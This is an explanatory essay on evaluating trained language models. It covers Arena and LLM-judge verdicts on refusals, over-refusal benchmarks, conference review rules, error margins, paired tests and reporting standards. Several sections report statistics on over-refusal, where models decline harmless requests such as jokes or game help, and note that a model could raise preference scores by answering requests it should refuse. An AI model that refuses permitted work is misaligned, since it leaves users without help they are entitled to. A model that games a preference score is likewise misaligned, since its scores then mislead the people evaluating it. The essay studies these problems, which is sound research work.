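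Chatbot Arena votes show the same dislike on a larger scale. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied 49,938 pairs of answers to single prompts. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which correctly categorized 88% of the held-out responses. His "ethical refusals" decline a request as harmful, illegal or inappropriate. His "technical refusals" decline for lack of information or ability, so they include abstentions as well as refusals for reasons such as having no access to live data.

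In the follow-up *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs with a standard prompt format from Zheng and colleagues. The table gives the percentages of wins, losses and ties.

| Judge | Ordinary answers | Ethical refusals | Technical refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 36 / 33 / 31 | 8 / 51 / 41 | 16 / 46 / 39 |
| GPT-4o | 46 / 44 / 9 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 59 / 14 |
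| Llama 3 70B | 50 / 47 / 3 | 27 / 58 / 15 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

Pasch points out that ethical refusals win almost four times as often when GPT-4o is the judge as when users are. Users called many more ties, perhaps often because both models had refused, so this ratio exaggerates the difference. If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals score 28.5% with users, 40.5% with GPT-4o and 34.5% with Llama. This reduces the gap between users and GPT-4o from 23 points to 12.

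His regressions allow a fairer comparison because they control for the length of each answer and whether the other model also refused. Again counting ties as half a win, his estimates imply the following losses in win rate compared with an ordinary answer.

| Judge | Ethical refusal | Technical refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 30 points | 18 points |
| GPT-4o | 9 points | 19 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 20 points | 27 points |

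Both LLM judges are more lenient than users towards ethical refusals, but neither is more lenient towards technical ones. A general preference for cautious or formal language probably does not explain this difference, because it should help both kinds of refusal. Pasch suggests that safety training has made these models favor ethical refusals, but he did not test this, and two judges from 2024 may not represent current ones.

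The difference doesn't show that the LLM judges are wrong. Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts, so a person who asks for something harmful also decides whether the refusal was good, while an LLM judge has no personal interest in getting the answer. Pasch takes no position on whether the users or the judges are right, though he warns of a feedback loop if developers use such judges for both training and evaluation. A developer who has GPT-4o label the training pairs would penalise ethical refusals much less than users do.

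Refusals have a modest effect on a model's overall rank because they are rare. Only 2.7% of the responses in Pasch's data were ethical refusals. By his estimates, a model that refuses five more prompts per hundred than its rival loses about 1.5 points of win rate with users, or roughly ten points on the Arena's scale. The model could drop a few places where scores are close, and some observers suspected this had happened to Claude in 2024. With GPT-4o as the judge, the same model would lose only about half a point of win rate.

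How a model refuses also matters. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the votes and technical refusals 13%, but answers that raised an ethical concern and still attempted the task won 27%. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate nine points higher. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a user study, in which users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. Training on such preferences will push a model towards partial answers, which is good for borderline questions but could be a failure for dangerous ones.

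Votes record what users prefer, and conversation logs can also show what they do after a refusal. LLMs choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared how often users sent another message in the two cases, using logs from 15 models. The estimates were precise enough for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

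In the other six, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. The estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was positive, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users trying the refused request again, so another message doesn't always mean the user is satisfied. The comparison also assumes that nothing else about near-identical prompts affects both the refusal and the user's next step. But the mixed results suggest that the effect of a refusal depends on who the users are, which an average over Arena votes can't show.

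### Why safety tests need harmless prompts

Neither users nor LLM judges give a direct measure of whether a model refuses the right requests. For that, researchers use prompts for which they have decided in advance what the model should do. Many of these tests contain only harmful prompts. Pasch describes SORRY-Bench, for example, as a set of scripted, high-risk questions designed to trigger refusals. On a test like this, a model that refuses everything scores 100%, even though it is useless. (The WMDP part of SOS-Bench has a similar weakness.)

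The remedy is to add harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024), an early test of this kind, combines such prompts with unsafe ones. Refusing a harmless prompt is called over-refusal, and Kireyev notes that researchers now treat it as a harm in itself. The next table uses invented models to show why a safety score needs to cover both kinds of prompt.

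| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Refuses half of all prompts at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| D | 90% | 95% | 92.5% |

On a test with only harmful prompts, the model that refuses everything would rank first, and C would rank above D. The average corrects both mistakes. Any model whose refusals don't depend on the prompt's content scores 50%, however often it refuses.

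The average still contains an implicit value judgment, because it gives one harmful answer and one needless refusal equal weight. It also ignores how common each kind of prompt is. Suppose that 2,000 real prompts include 20 harmful ones and 100 harmless ones that look harmful. C would answer one harmful prompt and refuse 40 harmless ones, while D would answer two and refuse five. Choosing C would prevent one harmful answer but add 35 needless refusals. That is probably not worthwhile if the harmful answer is a rude joke, but it probably is if the answer explains how to make a pathogen.

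Refusal rates contain measurement errors. They depend partly on whether a reply that declines the request but offers a legal alternative counts as a refusal (Pasch counts it as one). As a check, Pasch had GPT-4 Turbo label his 3,500 responses. Its agreement with his own labels was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, and in a sample of 50 disagreements he found that GPT-4 Turbo was wrong in 49. The two LLMs that Kireyev used to detect refusals gave the same label to 89% of first responses. If the refusal rates of two recipes differ by only a few points, the choice of classifier could determine which one looks safer. A low refusal rate on harmless prompts also doesn't show that the answers were good.

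Over-refusal also occurs outside specially written tests. Pasch ran the Arena prompts that had led to ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects harmful text, and it left 70% of them unflagged. Many of the unflagged prompts were requests for light-hearted jokes or help cheating in video games. The tool can miss harmful requests, so 70% is not an exact rate of over-refusal, but some of these refusals were clearly unnecessary.

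Users voted for ethical refusals slightly more often when the tool had flagged the prompt (11% of votes) than when it had not (7%). Even for flagged prompts, 43% of the refusals lost. A model could therefore raise its preference score by answering requests that it should refuse.

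## What reviewers ask for and what a results table should contain

If a results table contains only a win rate, a model that answers requests it should refuse can look better aligned than one that refuses them. Reviewers can ask for the missing columns before publication. The large machine-learning conferences tell reviewers to check whether the results support the claims, and some ask authors for error bars, but their general rules for papers and reviewers have no separate item on scores from an LLM judge.

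### What the written rules cover

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are large machine learning conferences. ACL Rolling Review organises peer review for the main language processing conferences. The table compares their instructions to authors or reviewers.

| Document | Statistical uncertainty | Reproducibility | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 checklist | Error bars, confidence intervals or tests for the main claims | Details needed to reproduce the main results; versions of existing datasets and models | No separate item |
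| ACL Rolling Review checklist | Error bars or summary statistics; whether a score is from one run, an average or a maximum | Size of the test set; versions and settings of evaluation software | No separate item |
| ICML 2026 review form | No separate item | One factor in the overall recommendation | No separate item |
| ICLR 2026 reviewer guide | No separate item | One of the strengths or weaknesses to consider | No separate item |

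The two checklists are less strict than they look. NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist, but authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a good reason, such as that error bars would require too much computation, so a paper can report a win rate without an interval and still satisfy the checklist.

Both checklists also call for more detail about human judges than about LLM judges. Authors who pay people to compare answers must say whether the paper includes the full instructions, but this item doesn't apply if an LLM does the same task. NeurIPS does ask authors to describe any LLM that is an "important, original, or non-standard component" of their core methods, but authors could argue that a judge is part of the evaluation, not the method. The ACL Rolling Review item on evaluation software covers the model and its settings. This item arguably applies to LLM judges, though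 its examples are older scoring programs such as ROUGE.

Papers that propose a new benchmark face closer scrutiny. NeurIPS has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, where it tells reviewers to assess whether a proposed metric is valid and statistically sound. A paper that proposes a training method and only uses the benchmark goes to the main track, where NeurIPS asks reviewers more generally whether the claims are well supported.

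ICML asks reviewers to check whether empirical claims follow from the results, and it lists weak evaluation among the grounds for rejection. That general check may be the most useful one for alignment papers. If an abstract claims better reasoning but the paper reports only win rates, a reviewer can object that the results don't support the claim, without needing a special rule about judges.

A reviewer can also ask for the missing test. ICLR allows requests for extra experiments if they are limited in scope and validate existing results. Running a finished model on GSM8K requires no new training, so it should qualify. Since October 2024, ACL Rolling Review has let authors report common faults in reviews, which can include demanding an experiment that would merely be nice to have. An accuracy test is more than that if the abstract claims more accurate answers.

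The placement of the result also matters because ICLR does not require reviewers to read appendices, and it limits the main text of 2027 submissions to nine pages. In its template, NeurIPS calls it inappropriate to use an appendix for critical experiments that support the main claims. This wording may not cover SimPO's accuracy scores, which were in an appendix, because they limited the paper's claims instead of supporting them. ICML has a broader rule that anything critical to evaluating the paper must be in the main body.

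The evidence in this section comes from written rules, which don't show what reviewers ask for in practice. ICLR publishes its reviews, and ICML publishes those of accepted papers, so someone could count how often reviewers of alignment papers request accuracy tests, length control, a second judge, human checks or safety tests. ICLR also reprints one critical review as a model for others, though it is about reinforcement learning rather than alignment. The reviewer asks "Why so few runs", objects that most results are not statistically significant, and suspects that the competing method was poorly tuned. All three objections would apply equally to a table of win rates.

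### What authors still report

Feuer and colleagues recommend that reviewers insist on general-purpose benchmarks, such as their own SOS-Bench, when authors make broad claims about a method. They also call for more tests of specific abilities, such as IFEval for instruction following. Reports need both, because a broad average can hide a loss in one ability, as the average of six accuracy tests hid the drop in SimPO's maths scores.

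Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose *IRPO*, a variant of DPO, in the Findings of EACL, a European conference on language processing. IRPO trains a second model to distinguish winning answers from losing ones and uses its output to set a different reward margin for each pair. SimPO uses one fixed margin, which developers have to tune.

The main table contains only preference scores, from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and no confidence intervals. In the introduction, Jang and colleagues report that IRPO significantly outperforms methods with the same number of settings to tune, by up to 15.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. That figure matches IRPO's lead over DPO in raw win rate on Mistral-Instruct. The next table gives all five scores for IRPO and DPO as percentages.

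| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, raw | Arena-Hard, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRPO | 38.1 | 28.1 | 21.7 | 16.1 | 18.9 |
| DPO | 22.7 | 25.4 | 19.1 | 19.0 | 23.1 |
| IRPO's lead | +15.4 | +2.7 | +2.6 | −2.9 | −4.2 |

IRPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 falls from 15.4 points to 2.7 when length is controlled. On Arena-Hard, IRPO is ahead on the raw score but behind on both corrected scores. A second version of IRPO, which divides the reward by answer length as SimPO does, leads DPO by only 6.7 points in raw win rate. Longer answers therefore probably explain much of the 15.4-point lead.

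Readers can see all this because Jang and colleagues included the corrected scores in their table. They also ran five tests with known answers, including GSM8K and MATH, to check whether training had damaged the model's abilities, which is a sensible use of correctness scores in a paper whose main claim is about preference. We can't tell from one paper what is typical, however, and the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 reports give preference and correctness scores side by side.

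### How large a difference has to be

A score from a few hundred prompts would have been somewhat different with another few hundred of the same kind. If a model's true success rate is p and the test has n prompts, the standard error of its score is

√[p(1 − p)/n]

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. In repeated tests with fresh prompts, the score would be within that margin of the true rate about 95% of the time. When two models answer separate sets of prompts, both scores vary, so the margin on their difference is about 1.4 times the margin on a single score.

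| Test | Prompts | Margin for one score near 50% | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 500 | ±4.4 points | ±6.2 points |
| IFEval | 541 | ±4.2 | ±6.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | ±3.5 | ±4.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | ±2.7 | ±3.8 |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | ±1.5 | ±2.1 |

Halving a margin requires four times as many prompts, and a margin of ±1 point for a score near 50% requires about 9,600. Margins are smaller for scores far from 50%. A GSM8K score of 90%, for example, has a margin of ±1.6 points. The AlpacaEval margin is also slightly too large, because its judge gives a probability for each prompt instead of a win or loss, and probabilities vary less.

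By this standard, only the 15.4-point lead in the IRPO table is clearly more than chance. The margin is about ±4.3 points on the 2.7-point lead and about ±5 on the three Arena-Hard differences. These margins are rough because the corrected scores come from a regression, but they suggest that IRPO's lead in the raw Arena-Hard score and its deficit in the corrected scores could both be due to chance.

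The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If a model refuses all 50 prompts in a small safety test, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which ACL Rolling Review suggests for scores such as accuracy, uses exact probabilities and gives a range of 92.9% to 100% for the refusal rate, so the model could still answer one harmful request in 15. The NeurIPS checklist also warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

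### Comparing answers to the same prompts

Researchers can detect smaller differences than these margins suggest, because every model in the table answers the same prompts. Suppose that a model trained with recipe A solves 80% of the GSM8K problems and a model trained with recipe B solves 77%. If the two models had answered separate sets of problems, the margin on the difference would be ±3.1 points, and the three-point lead could be due to chance.

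A paired test looks at the individual problems instead. As before, let a be the share that only A solves and b the share that only B solves. Each problem adds 1 to A's lead, subtracts 1 or changes nothing, so the standard error of the lead is

√[(a + b − (a − b)²)/n]

If A alone solves 6% of the problems (about 79) and B alone solves 3% (about 40), the margin is ±1.6 points, about half of what it was. If the recipes were equally good, these 119 problems would split roughly evenly, and A would usually have solved between 49 and 70 of them. The actual count, 79, is well outside that range. This is McNemar's test, which uses only the problems that exactly one recipe solves.

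Pairing helps most when the two models succeed and fail on the same problems. If A alone solved 15% of the problems and B alone solved another 12%, A's lead would still be three points, but the margin of error would be ±2.8 points, barely smaller than with separate samples. Models trained from the same SFT checkpoint with different recipes will probably agree on many problems, so a paired test suits them.

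The same method works for win rates. For each prompt, researchers subtract the judge's preference for B over the baseline from its preference for A over the baseline, then average the differences. If the two preferences have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the margin on AlpacaEval falls from ±4.9 points to ±3.5. Readers can't do this calculation from the two averages in a results table, so authors need to do it themselves or publish the result for every prompt.

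None of these margins includes differences between training runs. Most developers train only one or a few models with each recipe, and another run with a different random seed could produce a better or worse model. A paired test can show that one trained model beats another on this kind of prompt, but showing that one recipe beats another requires several runs of each. For this reason, NeurIPS asks authors to state which sources of variation their error bars cover, and ACL Rolling Review asks whether a score is from a single run or the best of several.

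Reporting only the best of several scores also tends to inflate the result. If a team tries ten equally good settings that score near 50% on AlpacaEval and reports the highest score, that score will be up to about 2.7 points too high on average. The bias is smaller if the ten models tend to win on the same prompts. ACL Rolling Review tells authors not to tune on the test set and to report which data they used to choose their settings. Jang and colleagues describe their scores as "best-tuned", so readers especially need to know how they did the tuning.

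### What to disclose about a preference score

A correctness score depends on the test questions, the answer key and the settings used to produce the answers. A preference score also depends on the judge, its instructions and the baseline. The table lists suggested details to report about each.

| Item | Example of a sufficient description |
|---|---|
| Judge and version | gpt-4-1106-preview |
| Judge's prompt | The full text, including the scale and whether the judge may call a tie |
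| Baseline | The stored answers of GPT-4-0314, with their average length |
| Answer order | Both orders for every pair; conflicting verdicts count as a tie |
| Decoding | Temperature, token limit and chat template for the models; temperature for the judge |

A results table should give the exact version of the judge, not just its brand name. Jang and colleagues give theirs as GPT-4 Turbo, a name that OpenAI used for several versions. Even within one paper, scores on the same benchmark can come from different judges. Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard with its standard judge at the time, gpt-4-1106-preview, but switched to GPT-4o mini to save money in their experiment with false and sarcastic answers. The scores from that experiment should be compared only with one another.

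The baseline matters partly because pairwise preferences between texts need not be transitive, as Feuer and colleagues note. A judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. One model could therefore do better than another against GPT-4 and still lose when the two are compared directly. If the claim is that a new recipe beats DPO, the judge should also compare those two models directly.

Decoding settings control how a model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, it picks the most likely next token each time, and higher temperatures make the output more random. Different settings may be one reason the same model gets different scores in different papers. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any further training, has a length-controlled win rate of 26.0% in the SimPO paper and 22.9% in the table by Jang and colleagues. This three-point gap is larger than IRPO's corrected lead over DPO. The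 gap could also be ordinary variation, since repeated AlpacaEval runs in the Olmo 3 project had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so two scores for one model can differ by three. Either way, authors should rerun the starting model instead of copying its score from another paper.

Once a company withdraws the judge model, nobody can repeat the comparison, even with this information. Publishing the answers and the verdicts lets other researchers recheck the calculations and give the same answers to a newer judge. It also makes a second judge cheaper, since the models don't have to write their answers again, although two judges that agree may still share a bias. Feuer and colleagues observe that trying several judges isn't yet standard practice, most likely because of the cost.

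### An example table

The models and numbers in the next table are invented. Two recipes, P and Q, start from the same SFT checkpoint. The win rates are against a baseline whose answers average 450 tokens, on 805 open-ended prompts. Accuracy and attempt rate come from 1,000 short factual questions, and the refusal rates from 500 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones that look harmful. Each margin applies to a single score.

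| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length (tokens) | Accuracy | Attempt rate | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 15% ± 2.5 | 18% | 260 | 40% ± 3.0 | 90% | 88% | 8% |
| Recipe P | 38% ± 3.4 | 27% | 640 | 41% ± 3.0 | 99% | 84% | 4% |
| Recipe Q | 29% ± 3.1 | 30% | 430 | 39% ± 3.0 | 70% | 95% | 6% |

A paper with only the first column would report P as the winner, and one with only the second would probably report Q, although each column supports a narrower claim.

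| Column | Claim it supports here | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | The judge prefers P's answers to the baseline's more often than Q's | P's answers are more accurate |
| Length-controlled win rate | Both recipes improve on the checkpoint even after a correction for length | Q is better than P at equal length, since the gap of three points is within the margin of about ±4.4 |
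| Mean length | P writes about two and a half times as much as the checkpoint | The extra text is padding |
| Accuracy | Neither recipe had a large effect on how many questions the model gets right | Accuracy stayed exactly the same |
| Attempt rate | Q abstains much more often than P | Q abstains on the right questions |
| Harmful prompts refused | Q refuses more of them than the checkpoint | P refuses fewer than the checkpoint, since a fall of four points is within the margin of about ±4.3 |
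| Harmless prompts refused | P refuses fewer of them than the checkpoint | P's answers to them are good |

Some claims need two columns in the results table. Recipe P answers 41% of the factual questions correctly and 58% wrongly, and abstains on 1%. Recipe Q answers 39% correctly and 31% wrongly, and abstains on 30%. Accuracy alone makes the recipes look almost identical, but Q makes little more than half as many errors. Q is right on 56% of the questions it attempts, compared with 41% for P, so it seems to abstain mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

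Similarly, Q's higher refusal rate on harmful prompts would be less impressive if it had also refused more harmless ones. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts is two points below the checkpoint's, within the margin of about ±3.2, so the results show no sign of a general increase in refusals.

A paired test would reduce the uncertainty about accuracy, but probably not enough to show whether it improved. If P and the checkpoint disagreed on only 10% of the questions, the margin on P's one-point lead would still be ±2.0 points. To claim that P or Q improved factual accuracy, the authors would need a larger effect or several times as many questions.

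The table also has no column for maths, coding or instruction following, so it can't support a claim that either recipe improves reasoning. A separate column for each ability named in the abstract would be more useful than one average, and each column should include the SFT checkpoint's accuracy so that readers can see any loss.
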